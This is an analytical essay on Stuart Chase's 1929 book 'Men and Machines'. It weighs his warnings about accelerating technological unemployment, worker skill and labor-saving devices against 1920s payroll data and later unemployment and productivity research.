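# Stuart Chase's Men and Machines (1929) and its forecasts about work

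## The book and its warning about jobs

*Men and Machines* is a popular survey of how machinery affects the people who live and work with it. Its author, Stuart Chase (1888–1985), was an American economist who had trained as an accountant. Macmillan published the book in May 1929, five months before the stock market crash. TIME's reviewer listed his Harvard degree, his investigation of the meat packer Armour & Co. for the Federal Trade Commission, his war work with the Food Administration, and his presidency of the Labor Bureau, Inc., a New York office that served trade unions.

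Chase opens with earlier writers' judgments of the machine. The pessimists include Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* describes a society that destroyed its machines out of fear, and Austin Freeman, who thought factory work turned craftsmen into a lower kind of human being. The enthusiasts include Henry Ford and the historian Charles Beard, who believed mechanical power frees people from drudgery. Chase complains that nearly all of them state conclusions without facts to support them, and he proposes to count instead. He begins with himself, reporting that he spends about two hours a day in direct contact with machines and does not feel enslaved by them.

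Reviewers took little notice of what Chase wrote about jobs, and neither TIME's review nor the Spectator's mentions unemployment. TIME picked out mechanized war as the worst danger in the book. The Spectator's *A Billion Wild Horses* (1929), which appeared a month after the stock market crash, called the book "stimulating and provocative" and listed the dangers as war, the strain on an interlocked industrial system and the waste of natural resources.

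The number of unemployed had caused a public quarrel the year before. In March 1928 the Senate, at the urging of Senator Robert Wagner, asked the Secretary of Labor how many Americans were out of work. *Ethelbert Stewart*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' history named after its head at the time, records the answer as 1.9 million. Wagner thought the true number was three times as large. The Bureau had never counted the unemployed and had only the "shrinkage" in employers' payroll reports to work from. *Unemployment* (1928), a wire report in the Wanganui Chronicle, gave the exact figure, 1,874,050, but as the increase in unemployment since 1925 rather than the total. Chase's own Labor Bureau, Inc. estimated 4 million. W. Jett Lauck, in *The New Industrial Revolution and Wages*, preferred that estimate and called the government's absurd. Chase recalled guesses from a few hundred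 thousand to six million and concluded that nobody really knew.

### Why new work might stop appearing

Chase opens Chapter XI, "Jobs", by conceding that since James Watt's steam engine, machines had repeatedly thrown people out of work and new work had always turned up in the end. In England, he writes, machines made goods cheaper, buyers at home and abroad bought more of them, and the growing trades hired. Many economists expected this process to continue indefinitely. They held the absorption view, which is that cheaper goods, new wants and new industries eventually re-employ the workers whom machines displace. Chase agrees that this had happened in the past, though he adds that it rescued workers as a class but often failed them as individuals. His evidence for past absorption is that from 1860 to about 1920 American unemployment rose and fell without growing faster than the population.

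Chase worried that that record might not continue. He distinguished ordinary technological unemployment from a worse kind he called accelerating unemployment. Technological unemployment occurs when machines or methods let fewer workers produce the same output. Accelerating unemployment keeps growing because machines displace workers faster than new jobs appear. He gave three reasons for thinking accelerating unemployment might have begun.

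Chase argues that mass production and automatic machinery had spread through factories so fast since the depression of 1921 that adjustments which once could take years now had to happen in months.

Chase also argues that selling and delivering goods could not keep absorbing the people whom factories released. The costs of distribution had tripled since 1870, and Chase estimated that the country already had at least one distributor for every producer. He supposes that there must be a limit to how many people can work between the factory and the customer. Meanwhile, office machines were replacing skilled clerks. This part of his case is weak, because he shows that distribution had grown enormously, which is not evidence that the growth was about to stop.

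The third reason concerns purchasing power, the money consumers have to buy what industry can make. Suppose a new machine lets a factory make the same shoes with half the labor. If the price of shoes falls, customers have money left over, and spending it creates work for other people. If the price stays the same, customers have nothing extra to spend, and the shoemakers who lost their jobs have less than before. Chase notes that prices had not been falling rapidly.

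This is the most serious of his reasons, because it explains how the old mechanism of recovery could fail. But when prices hold steady, the saving goes to owners as profit or to the remaining workers as higher wages, and they too can spend or invest it. Chase's conclusion follows only if much of that money lies idle or goes into new plant whose output nobody can afford. The chapter does not establish this. It refers readers to the reform program of William Foster and Waddill Catchings, who held that consumers' incomes tend to lag behind production.

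Chase also writes that all competent economists agreed that purchasing power had fallen behind invention. They did not agree that lasting unemployment would follow. In a memorandum printed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report on Employment Statistics* (1931), the economist Ewan Clague cites Paul Douglas of the University of Chicago as speaking for a large class of economists who considered unemployment caused by invention wholly temporary because, they argued, one industry hires while another dismisses workers.

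### The evidence from payrolls

Chase's main evidence is Department of Commerce figures on what he calls productive workers. Between 1919 and 1925, agriculture lost 600,000 of them, manufacturing 900,000 and the railroads 175,000, while mining stayed level. The total fell by 1,675,000, from about 25.1 million to 23.4 million, and he estimates the loss by 1929 at over two million. He says the number of people working in factories had risen at every census for a hundred years but had now fallen.

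Machines cannot account for all of that fall. More than a third of it was in agriculture, where, as *Ethelbert Stewart* notes, farmers were suffering from depressed prices. Low prices push people off the land even when farms do not mechanize.

The factory figures are more informative. Chase reprints an index that Evans Clark compiled for the *New York Times*, with 1914 set at 100. The last column shows output per worker, which is production divided by the number of employees.

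| Year | Factory employees | Production | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1919 | 129 | 147 | 114 |
| 1924 | 116 | 158 | 136 |
| 1927 | 115 | 170 | 148 |

Chase had good grounds for writing that "some mighty corner has been rounded." From 1919 to 1927 output per worker rose by about 30 percent while production rose by only 16 percent, so factories needed 11 percent fewer people. The change looks even sharper in a statement on behalf of organized labor in *Unemployment in the United States*, the record of a 1930 congressional hearing. According to the statement, output per factory wage earner grew by 11 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 53 percent in the next ten.

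Employment, however, did not fall steadily. Clark's employment index lost 14 points after 1919, 13 of them by 1924, in a period that included a severe depression. From 1924 to 1927 factories cut almost no jobs while production kept climbing. The starting year, 1919, was also the top of a boom. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research, factory employment rose steadily to 1919, dropped in the recession that followed and then rose again until 1929. Measured from 1914, Clark's own index shows a gain of 15 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly factory series was also slow to pick up new firms and industries, and Federal Reserve statisticians found that it ran low by nearly 2 percent a year, as *Ethelbert Stewart* reports.

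Clark had presented his figures in February 1928 as a sign that machines were putting men out of work. According to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*, he overstated the case, since unemployment was then 4.2 percent. That left open where the factory workers had gone, a question The New Republic (1927) had already raised without finding an obvious answer in railroads, mines, farms or construction.

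Chase lists the "blotting paper" trades that had absorbed workers between 1920 and 1928, and gives the number of jobs added in some of them: 525,000 in hotels and apartment houses, 185,000 in teaching, 169,000 in hairdressing and beauty work, 150,000 in moving pictures, 125,000 in radio, and smaller gains among insurance agents, telephone staff and the professions. These add up to 1,380,000. He gives no numbers for salesmen, garage hands, filling-station attendants, taxi and truck drivers or road builders, and only a casual guess of 500,000 for bootleggers. The years do not match exactly, but the jobs he could count offset about four-fifths of the 1,675,000 that had disappeared. His forecast depends on how many more people these trades could take, but he gives no estimate and had no evidence for one.

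Organized labor thought the new trades had provided far too few jobs. Its statement in *Unemployment in the United States* puts the need at more than six million new jobs since 1919, most of them for a growing population, and reports that 9 percent of trade-union members were out of work in June 1929, when production was at a record high. Later estimates are hard to reconcile with a shortfall on that scale. The Committee on Economic Security, a federal body of the 1930s, put average unemployment in 1929 at 1,813,000. Its minimum figures for 1922 to 1927 range from 1.5 to 3.4 million with no upward trend, and it had no estimate for 1928. These numbers are rough, but if they are even nearly right, most of the six million people who needed jobs had found some kind of work by the time Chase's book came out.

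### Lubin's survey of discharged workers

These totals don't show what happens to workers who lose their jobs. Chase used a survey by Isador Lubin, an economist at the Brookings Institution, to show this. Lubin published it as *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry* (1929). He traced about 750 workers whom firms in Baltimore, Worcester and Chicago had laid off because of technical improvements.

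Chase reported that only 40 percent of the workers discharged in the year before September 1928 had found new jobs. Of these, a third had moved to an entirely different industry, nearly all were doing an unfamiliar kind of work, and a quarter had waited six months or more for a job. The summary of Lubin's results in *Unemployment in the United States* differs on several points. In the summary, only a third of the re-employed had stayed in the same industry, so Chase seems to have reversed the proportion and understated the upheaval. He overstated how many had changed their kind of work completely, which was 54 percent rather than nearly all. The summary also puts the share idle for six months or more at 32 percent, compared with Chase's 25. These two figures may cover different groups. Chase's covers only those who had found jobs, while the summary equates 35 persons with 5 percent, which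 implies a base of about 700, close to the whole survey. Chase may also have worked from early results.

Some of the summary's findings would have supported Chase's case. Almost half of the men who found work took a pay cut, few men over 45 found work at all, and only 15 percent of the workers surveyed got into the "newer" industries that were supposed to absorb them. One skilled lathe operator ended up running a mixer in a cement brick plant.

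Chase called the survey "probably a fair sample" of every industrial community. It is good evidence that displaced workers faced long searches and lower pay. It cannot show whether the country as a whole was running out of jobs, because it followed only people who had lost one. Chase himself describes the same hardships in the nineteenth century, when by his own account new work did eventually appear.

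### The arithmetic of saved labor

Chase closes the chapter with a calculation. Total output equals the number of workers, times the hours each one works, times output per hour. If output per hour doubles, society can make the same goods with half the workers and leave the other half idle, keep everyone and halve the working day, or keep everyone working full days and produce twice as much. Unemployment is therefore only one possible result of a better machine. It grows when output rises more slowly than output per hour and hours do not fall to make up the difference.

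Chase's own "ideal" combines a one-third cut in hours with a two-thirds rise in output, which he thinks would be enough to end poverty and hard work for good. Output per hour would have to rise to two and a half times its previous level (5/3 ÷ 2/3). If it only doubled, the same cut in hours would leave room for only a third more goods. If the whole economy had matched the pace of Clark's factories, 30 percent in eight years, output per hour would have taken about 28 years to reach two and a half times its starting level. Chase offers the combination as a rough illustration and sets no timetable. He says that hours had in fact fallen a little and output had risen considerably, though by less than the machines allowed.

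### Ford's tractors and the count of jobs

In the chapter before "Jobs," Chase set out a rule for judging claims about labor-saving machines, which "Jobs" does not always follow. His example came from Henry Ford, who reported that ten tractors in Armenia had plowed 1,000 acres in eleven days, work that would have taken 500 men and 1,000 oxen by local methods. With one man to a tractor, that is an advantage of fifty to one. But Ford also reported official tests in England in which plowing by tractor cost half as much as plowing with horses, "every factor taken into consideration," an advantage of only two to one.

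Chase attributes the difference to labor that the first comparison omits. People have to build the tractor factory, supply its materials, make and sell the tractor, repair it, produce its fuel and eventually replace it. Since nobody can trace all this work directly, he suggests money cost as a rough measure. He is distinguishing gross displacement, the number of workers a machine replaces at one task, from net displacement, which subtracts the work of building, selling, powering and repairing the machine, and other new work that follows.

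The principle is sound, but the example proves less than Chase thought, because it changes the animal, the country and the unit of measurement at once. Chase says that local conditions explain only a small part of the shrinkage. But by Ford's numbers, each Armenian plowman with two oxen took eleven days to plow two acres, when an acre was traditionally one day's plowing for one team. Much of the fifty-to-one advantage must have come from how slow the local method was.

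Chapter XI still gives many gross counts of displaced workers. A floor-sanding machine puts five men out of work. Two men charge a steel furnace that used to need fourteen, and seven cast as much pig iron as sixty once did. On the liner *California*, three firemen replace 120 stokers. In Austria, 12,000 new machines took over the work of 40,000 to 50,000 men in one year. Chase's own rule requires him to subtract the people who made, sold and serviced the equipment, but he doesn't do so in any of these cases. He acknowledges in his closing summary that building and servicing machines employs some of the displaced, but he doesn't say how many.

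The national totals are less open to this criticism. Machine builders work in factories too, so a count of all factory employees already includes them. But it leaves out jobs outside factories. In his chapter on saving labor, Chase himself reprints a table of 3,732,000 Americans who owed their work to the automobile, fewer than 800,000 of them in vehicle, parts and tire factories. The rest were drivers, mechanics, dealers, oil workers and others. This total is also a gross figure that doesn't subtract displaced jobs, and many of the 900,000 truck drivers must have replaced men with horses and wagons. Even so, it is more than twice the loss of productive workers that alarmed him.

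Clague's memorandum for the Bureau of Labor Statistics helps explain how both sets of figures could be true. Among the industries the Bureau studied, output per man-hour rose fastest in cars and tires between 1914 and 1925. Cheaper products attracted so many new buyers that neither industry had cut its workforce. Clague concluded that rising productivity measures potential displacement, much of which may never turn into unemployment. He also noted, in Chase's favor, that the jobs lost are often at a backward firm that never bought the new machine and closes because it cannot compete. Counting job losses only where the machine is used misses these.

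### How firm the forecast was

Chase words his warning carefully. He introduces accelerating unemployment as a question that was beginning to worry thoughtful students, and he calls his three reasons "moderately reasonable theories." He comes closest to a verdict when he writes, "I am seriously afraid that accelerating unemployment is here." The bleakest line in the chapter, "the better able we are to produce, the worse we shall be off," applies only if purchasing power has reached its limit. He is also more cautious than some of the people he cites. A manufacturer writing in the *Atlantic* expected the whole industrial structure to topple, but Chase declines to go that far.

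Chase was much bolder about particular trades than about the economy as a whole. He predicted that dial telephones would replace every operator handling local calls in Washington by 1930, and that sound films would cost most cinema musicians their jobs within a few years. He gave no date, rate of increase or level of unemployment that would confirm his forecast for the whole economy. Two of his authorities were no more exact. Ethelbert Stewart, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, thought the unemployment of 1928 was "perhaps" the start of something more or less permanent, and the economist Horace Taylor predicted a steady increase without saying how large.

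This vagueness makes the forecast hard to test. A bad year, or even the Depression that began a few months later, would not by itself prove Chase right, because slumps have other causes and he claimed that, over the long run, machines would eliminate jobs faster than new work appeared. He also allowed that the acceleration might not have arrived. Even then, he wrote, the misery of normal unemployment went on, and he thought that reason enough to change how the country managed its industry.

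## What happened to jobs after 1929

In 1929 the absorption view had official backing. The Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929), a panel of business, labor and government leaders under Herbert Hoover, surveyed the American economy since 1922 and concluded that "wants are almost insatiable; that one want satisfied makes way for another." It listed things that families still lacked. Fewer than 5 percent of homes with electricity had an electric refrigerator, fewer than a third had a washing machine, and about 70 percent of all homes had no radio.

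The committee did not deny that machines were putting people out of work. Its report was one of the first documents to use the term "technological unemployment," according to *Technological unemployment* (2019). But the members said that "mass services" such as hotels, restaurants, insurance, schools and entertainment employed millions of people whom farms, mines and factories no longer needed. They wrote that the timely growth of these trades had "saved our country from a critical unemployment problem." Chase had named several of the same trades, but he and the committee disagreed about how much longer those trades could keep hiring.

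The absorption view also rested on an old argument about spending. The economist Hans Neisser (1942), who thought the argument mistaken, traced it to J. R. McCulloch. In 1825 McCulloch reasoned that an economy cannot produce too much of everything, and so cannot have too many workers either. Paul Douglas and Aaron Director revived the idea in 1931. They argued that whoever receives the money a machine saves will spend it on something else, which takes labor to produce. They held that machines could cause unemployment only temporarily, while spending slowly shifted and workers moved to other industries.

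According to the committee's figures, prices fell by only 0.1 percent a year between 1922 and 1927, much as Chase had said, but the purchasing power of wages rose by 2.1 percent a year. Output per worker in the factory index that Chase reprinted was growing by about 3 percent a year. Workers who kept their jobs therefore seem to have received a good part of the gain, though not all of it, and the argument still depends on somebody spending or investing the rest. Alvin Hansen, another economist of the time, was less sure that the process would work. According to *Mechanization in Industry* (Jerome, 1934), he thought that rigid wages could delay the rehiring of displaced workers and under some conditions prevent it.

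### Unemployment from 1929 to 1948

Lebergott (1957), in *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954*, compiled the series that historians have long used as the standard one.

| Year | Unemployed | Percent of civilian labor force |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 1,380,000 | 3.2 |
| 1929 | 1,550,000 | 3.2 |
| 1933 | 12,830,000 | 24.9 |
| 1937 | 7,700,000 | 14.3 |
| 1938 | 10,390,000 | 19.0 |
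| 1939 | 9,480,000 | 17.2 |
| 1944 | 670,000 | 1.2 |
| 1948 | 2,064,000 | 3.4 |

Estimates of unemployment in the later 1930s differ mainly in how they count people on work relief. From 1933 the federal government hired millions of people for emergency projects, most of them in construction, through agencies such as the Works Progress Administration. Lebergott counted these people as unemployed because he wanted to measure the lack of regular work. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, objected that they worked 24 to 40 hours a week at competitive wages and were no longer looking for a job. Counting them as employed lowers the unemployment rate by 4 to 7 percentage points from 1934 to 1941. The rate for 1936 falls from 17 percent to about 10 percent.

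Darby had a stake in the correction because he believed that economies return to full employment fairly quickly if undisturbed, and the old figures for the 1930s were the main evidence against him. His count better measures how many people had no work at all, but Lebergott's is more useful for judging Chase's forecast. Chase was asking whether industry would find new places for displaced workers, and a job on a relief project is a sign that it had not. On either count, unemployment was still far above its 1929 level three years into the recovery.

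Estimates of unemployment in the 1920s also differ. David Weintraub, whose estimates appeared in the federal report *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), put unemployment at 6 percent of the labor supply in 1920 and 10 percent in 1929, three times Lebergott's figure for 1929. If Weintraub was right, the boom left many more people idle than the absorption view implies. But his estimates do not show the steady growth in unemployment that Chase feared. The rate moved between 10 and 13 percent from 1923 to 1929 and was lowest in 1929.

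### Explanations of the Depression

Many people blamed machines for unemployment. In *Technology and Livelihood*, a survey of federal research for the Russell Sage Foundation, van Kleeck (1944) explained why this idea spread. As business recovered between 1933 and 1937, employment rose more slowly than production, and many industries needed fewer workers than before to make the same output. The phrase "technological unemployment" became more common, and the slump of 1938 added to people's anxiety.

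Other economists blamed a collapse in demand. Meredith Givens estimated that mechanization explained at most 10 to 15 percent of joblessness, and attributed the rest to "idle machines rather than the busy machines." Amy Sue Bix quotes him in her history *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000), which Econlib excerpts. Applied to the 12.8 million unemployed in 1933, his estimate gives at most 1.3 to 1.9 million people, which would have been a serious problem in an ordinary year. Darby blamed the Federal Reserve, citing the "heroic ineptness" of its policy.

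The Marxist writer Lewis Corey, in *The Decline of American Capitalism*, rejected the idea that technology by itself leaves people permanently without work. He argued that displacement lasts only if production grows too slowly or if working hours do not fall as output per worker rises. Chase's arithmetic of saved labor leads to the same condition, but Corey added that capitalism could no longer meet it. Between 1899 and 1909, he wrote, factory output rose by 59 percent and productivity by 16 percent, so factories took on more than two million new wage earners. Between 1919 and 1929, output rose by 38 percent and productivity by more than 40 percent, and factories cut jobs. He expected production to decline from then on while productivity kept rising.

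Corey knew the objection that displaced workers had gone into shops and services. He left those trades out of his calculation "for the sake of simplification," and added in a footnote that they had not grown enough to employ everyone and that much of their work was useless. The omission is serious because the committee's whole case rested on the service trades. His unemployment percentages, which rise from 6.4 percent in 1916–20 to 9.5 percent in 1927–29, also leave out those trades and cover only factories, coal mines, railroads and building.

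His figures for Germany allow a rough comparison of the two causes. German output was 40 percent lower in 1932 than in 1929, and productivity was 17 percent higher. The fall in output alone would have reduced the need for labor by 40 percent, and higher productivity increased the reduction to 49 percent (0.60 ÷ 1.17 = 0.51). In the United States, output per man-hour rose by 12 percent over the same three years, which would have cut the hours needed by about 11 percent if production had held steady. So machines and better methods made the slump worse for workers, but most of the lost work came from the fall in production.

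Mechanization may also have contributed to the slump in a way unrelated to displacement. Jerome pointed out that a mechanized economy employs many people to build machines, and that orders for machines are erratic. On one index of instability for 1922–29, machinery scored 6.6 and non-durable consumer goods 1.4. Businesses that stop expanding can put off buying equipment much more easily than families can put off buying food.

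### How investigators measured displacement

Harry Jerome began his study for the National Bureau of Economic Research during the boom. His staff inspected factories in 1925, wrote to others in 1928, and collected 356 labor-saving changes from 246 plants. Most were small, with nearly two-thirds saving fewer than ten workers each, and Jerome described the usual process as "nibbling away" at the staff. Together the changes took 5,572 people off their crews. But many of the crews were now producing more than before, and matching their new output by the old methods would have taken another 8,633 people.

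Jerome called savings of the second kind "constructive displacement." They include jobs that people lost and jobs that would have existed if output had grown without the machine. He used an imaginary industry to show how much the figure depends on the method of calculation. The industry has 100 workers making 1,000 units in 1927, 100 making 2,000 in 1928 and 150 making 6,000 in 1929. It dismisses nobody and hires 50 people. The 1929 output would have needed 600 workers by 1927 methods, which gives a displacement of 450. Measured instead by the fall in workers needed for the 1927 output, the displacement is 75. Adding up the savings year by year gives 250 using each year's own output, or 100 using the previous year's.

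The choice of method makes as much difference with real data. For tire factories between 1922 and 1929, the four methods give totals from 13,215 to 35,888. In agriculture, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put constructive displacement from 1919 to 1927 at 2,530,000 workers, but the number of workers actually fell by about 800,000 because farms produced more. Headlines about millions of workers replaced by machines could therefore be arithmetically correct but give little indication of how many people were looking for work.

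Jerome also reported Weintraub's estimates for factories, railroads and coal mines. Between 1920 and 1929, rising efficiency made 3,272,000 workers unnecessary and rising output created a need for 2,269,000, leaving a net loss of 1,003,000. Corey printed the same total and called those workers permanently displaced. Jerome more cautiously noted that the figure does not show how many people found jobs elsewhere, or separate the effect of machines from that of better management, mergers or harder work.

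Jerome acknowledged other gaps in the study. His staff did not follow the people who lost their jobs, so he relied on Lubin and on two similar surveys. No one had taken a census of unemployment at the height of the boom. The census of April 1930 asked jobless people why they were out of work, and only 4.2 percent of those without any job gave answers classed under "industrial policy," the heading that included machines. Jerome thought this figure was too low. More than a third of the answers were as vague as "no work," and a dismissed worker often cannot know the real cause.

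Jerome concluded that mechanization often caused unemployment that lasted long enough to be a serious problem, but he found no convincing evidence of "an ever larger permanent body of unemployed." The share of the population reporting an occupation had not declined significantly from one census to the next. He did accept that faster displacement probably means more people are between jobs at any moment, even if the individuals keep changing.

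Weintraub's figures allow a rough estimate of the size of that pool. He estimated that, except in recessions, factories took about a year and a half to reabsorb a given number of displaced workers. If factories displaced roughly 300,000 people a year and each was out of work for a year and a half, about 450,000 would have been unemployed at any one time, or 1 percent of the labor force. Chase did not distinguish between a larger pool and one that keeps growing. If machines began displacing people twice as fast, the pool would grow to 2 percent and then stop growing. For unemployment to keep rising, displacement would have to keep speeding up or the wait for a new job would have to keep getting longer. The wait did get much longer after 1929, when hardly anyone was hiring.

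### Rising productivity and the return of full employment

The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *A Great Leap Forward* (2011) that the Depression years were the most technologically progressive of the twentieth century. His evidence is the rapid growth between 1929 and 1941 of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital combined. This finding supports Chase in one respect. If companies were finding ways to make more with less while sales were weak, production had to rise well past its old peak before everyone could have a job again. That helps explain why so many people were still out of work in 1937.

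Corey had calculated that if production merely returned to its 1929 level, seven to nine million people would still be unemployed. In 1937, the best year of the recovery, Lebergott counts 7.7 million. But Corey also called a huge increase in normal unemployment "absolutely certain," and by 1944 only 670,000 people were unemployed. The war makes that year a poor test, since the armed forces had taken millions of young men and the government was buying everything that factories could make. The peacetime year 1948 is a better test. Unemployment was 3.4 percent, almost the same as in 1929, although industry had kept all the methods it had learned in between. Rapid technical progress was therefore compatible with full employment, provided that demand grew enough.

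The car industry had met that condition even earlier. R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Auto Workers, said that between 1923 and 1939 productivity in the industry rose by 134 percent, production by 212 percent and employment by 30 percent. The figures, which Econlib takes from Bix, are roughly consistent (3.12 ÷ 2.34 = 1.33), and Thomas had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of machines. In cigar making, large companies adopted rolling machines while people were smoking fewer cigars, and at least 56,000 jobs disappeared between 1921 and 1935. The machines were only one cause of that loss, but sales did not grow to offset it.

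### Chase's predictions about particular trades

Chase thought factory employment had passed its peak, and for the 1920s he was right. Even in 1929, according to *Unemployment in the United States*, factories had 585,000 fewer wage earners than in 1919 while producing 42 percent more. But his forecast was about fifty years early. Factory employment rose far above its 1920s level during and after the Second World War and peaked at about 19.5 million in 1979. By 2025 it had dropped below 13 million, and factories' share of all employment had long been shrinking.

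Chase had forecast that Washington's local telephone operators would be gone by 1930. In the country as a whole, the change was much slower. The Bell System employed more operators in 1930 (143,979) than in 1921 (118,470) because people were making so many more calls. Jerome cites an estimate that it would have needed another 69,421 if the number of calls handled per operator had not risen. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that mechanical switching dated from the 1880s, but that AT&T began to install it only in the late 1910s and then took decades to finish.

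Feigenbaum and Gross also studied how the switch to dialing affected women, for whom telephone operation had been one of the most common jobs. AT&T converted cities at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) compares changes in young women's employment between cities that had switched and cities that had not yet done so. This helps separate the effect of the new equipment from that of the Depression, which hit both kinds of city. The study uses census records for the whole population, and a second analysis links individual women's records from one census to the next to show what had become of operators ten years later.

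A decade after the change, women who had been operators when it happened were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Most operator jobs had gone, but overall employment did not fall among young women who entered the labor market afterwards, because clerical and service work, including some kinds that had not existed before, grew to replace those jobs.

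Chase had described the same split in earlier waves of mechanization. The study is much stronger evidence than Lubin's survey because it has a comparison group. But it covers only one occupation, so it cannot show what would happen if machines replaced many occupations in every city at once, which was Chase's larger fear. Whether the result counts as technological unemployment also depends on the definition. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) found that economists have used the term both for particular workers losing their jobs and for a rise in the overall unemployment rate. The operators' case fits the first sense but not the second.

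Chase's most accurately timed prediction was that sound films would displace most cinema musicians. Corey puts the number displaced at 9,885, half of all movie theater musicians, and Jerome also gives a reduction of about 50 percent. Chase thought typesetters were threatened too, but their jobs lasted much longer. Newspapers went on setting type in hot metal for decades, and *The New York Times* switched to computers only in 1978. In all these trades Chase correctly saw which jobs machines could do, but he was less accurate about when they would be adopted, which depended on how quickly companies chose to replace working equipment.

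### Was Chase right about purchasing power?

The timing of unemployment in the 1930s does not fit Chase's explanation, though the unemployment itself seemed to confirm his warning. If machines had been causing more and more unemployment since 1921, the rate should have climbed through the 1920s. In Lebergott's series, it was the same in 1929 as in 1923, then rose nearly eightfold in four years. Nothing in the studies of mechanization suggests that machines suddenly became so much more effective in the autumn of 1929.

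Neisser objected more generally that unemployment statistics alone could neither verify nor refute a theory of technological unemployment, because other forces also raise and lower employment. He compared arguing otherwise to denying gravity because very few people are falling toward the center of the earth. His objection also applies to Chase's opponents, since machines could have destroyed jobs even when there was full employment, as in 1929 or 1948, if something else created enough new ones. Neisser thought permanent technological unemployment was possible in theory, but he believed the public greatly exaggerated its extent.

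Chase was closer to right when he said that new work depends on purchasing power and that nothing guarantees there will be enough of it. Douglas and Director had assumed that whatever money a machine saved would soon be spent on something else. After 1929 a great deal of money went unspent, and people whom no machine had replaced lost their jobs too. By the late 1940s, according to Woirol's (1996) history of these debates, most economists who wrote on the question had come to a similar view, that no mechanism in the economy automatically finds new jobs for displaced workers.

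They did not take up Chase's pessimism along with it. If the trouble was too little spending, a government could increase spending, whatever machines the factories used. Such policies drew on the work of John Maynard Keynes. Woirol writes that their spread, together with wartime full employment, made the old fears disappear, and that by the early 1950s economists were as confident as they had been in the late 1920s. From 1946 to 1954 annual unemployment in the United States never rose above 5.5 percent.

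## The book's other forecasts: skill, leisure, war and planning

Chase gave only one of his nineteen chapters wholly to unemployment. The rest of the book covers how machines affect people's skills, free time and safety, and who should control the machines. Some of the forecasts on these subjects are easier to check than the one about jobs, because Chase gave numbers or a specific mechanism for them.

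### Skill and the "robots"

Critics feared that machines were turning workers into robots. The word came from a then-recent Czech play, and Chase used it for a worker who repeats a few motions at a machine's pace. He thought this kind of work was a temporary stage in the history of factories. The earliest machines gave a skilled worker more power and left his job much as it was. Later, manufacturers created the robots by splitting the work into small steps, so that unskilled people could feed the machines and carry away the output. Chase expected that fully automatic machines would then feed themselves, leaving only skilled inspectors, adjusters and repairers in the plant.

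Chase's best example of the automatic stage was a new plant for automobile frames, where machines straightened, riveted, assembled and painted the steel without human hands. The plant had to make 75,000 frames a year to cover its costs, which helps explain why few factories worked like this in 1929.

To estimate how many robots there were, he started from the 1920 census and subtracted.

| Group | Number |
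|---|---|
| Factory workers | 7,972,000 |
| Typists, drivers, miners, telephone staff and other machine workers | 2,193,000 |
| Total | 10,165,000 |
| Less half the factory workers (rounded) | −4,000,000 |
| Less drivers, brakemen, locomotive engineers and similar workers | −771,000 |
| Possible robots | 5,394,000 |

Engineers had told Chase that at least half of all factory workers did other work, such as cleaning, carrying and repairing, or used machines at their own pace. He removed the drivers and engineers from his count because their jobs were responsible and interesting. That left 5,394,000 people, or 5 percent of the population and 13 percent of workers, which he treated as an upper limit.

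Chase's result depends heavily on a deduction based on what the unnamed engineers told him. Without it, the total is about 9.4 million, or 23 percent of workers. Chase also left out monotonous hand work such as garment making, although he says elsewhere that it can be just as dull.

Chase expected the number of robots to keep falling, but he admitted that machine tenders and assemblers were both growing as a share of the car industry's workforce. Machine tenders made up 40 percent of its workers and assemblers 15 percent. (Chase mistakenly adds these up to 65 percent.) The country's most modern industry was therefore still in the stage he thought was ending.

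Economists have since found a turning point like the one he described. Goldin and Katz (1996) argue in *Technology, Skill, and the Wage Structure* that early factories reduced the demand for skill by replacing artisans, and that continuous-process and batch methods, as in oil refining and chemicals, later raised it. Every factory needs skilled people to install and maintain machines and less skilled people to make goods with them, so a new method's effect on the demand for skill depends on which group grows more.

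Their evidence comes partly from the 1940 census, which asked about schooling. About 28 percent of blue-collar men aged 18 to 34 had finished high school. The share was higher in oil refining, dairy products and aircraft, and lower in textiles, shoes and lumber. Industries with more capital per worker in 1909 tended to have better-educated workers in 1940. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, a fuller paper, finds that industries that ran more of their machinery on purchased electricity also tended to have better-educated workers.

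This supports Chase, but only for part of industry. The industries that Goldin and Katz class as high-education had a quarter of factory jobs in 1919. A diploma also does not guarantee interesting work. James Bright of Harvard, who studied thirteen automated plants in the 1950s, found that operators often needed less skill as the controls became more automatic.

Routine factory work did eventually shrink. Assemblers are now only a little over 1 percent of workers in the United States. There are still close to two million of them, though, so Equitable Growth (2014) exaggerates when it describes semi-skilled assembly-line work as nearly gone outside garment making and a few other trades. Chase was less accurate about what would replace these jobs. An automatic machine may need a skilled mechanic, but it needs fewer mechanics than the number of routine workers it replaces. Since about 1980 employment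 has grown in professional work and also in low-paid services such as cleaning, food preparation and home care.

### Why labor-saving machines saved so little labor

Chase asks how much work labor-saving devices save, a question he credits to John Stuart Mill. His test case is Middletown, the name sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd gave to Muncie, Indiana. The town had thousands of mechanical horsepower, yet its people seemed to work as hard as ever.

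Chase's main explanation is that people's wants had grown as fast as invention. Machines had saved labor on food, clothing and shelter, and people had then gone to work making radios, cosmetics, films and cars. For the car, he used figures from the 1928 *World Almanac*, grouped here by type of work.

| Work created by the automobile | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, parts and tire factories | 795,000 |
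| Truck drivers and chauffeurs | 1,400,000 |
| Repair shops and garages | 575,000 |
| Dealers and salesmen | 455,000 |
| Roads and road materials | 112,000 |
| Oil | 110,000 |
| Railroads, metal, finance, glass and other trades | 285,000 |
| Total | 3,732,000 |

Chase estimated that these people did about a billion days of new work a year. He thought drivers had not saved much effort either, because they would never have made about two-thirds of their trips without a car.

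Other savings disappeared in ways that consumers hardly noticed. A factory worker needed one roof at home and another at work. Inventions forced industry to rebuild its plant every decade or so, and cities kept digging up their streets to lay pipes and cables. Selling was especially expensive. A $3,000 car took about $180 of direct factory labor to make and $1,200 to sell.

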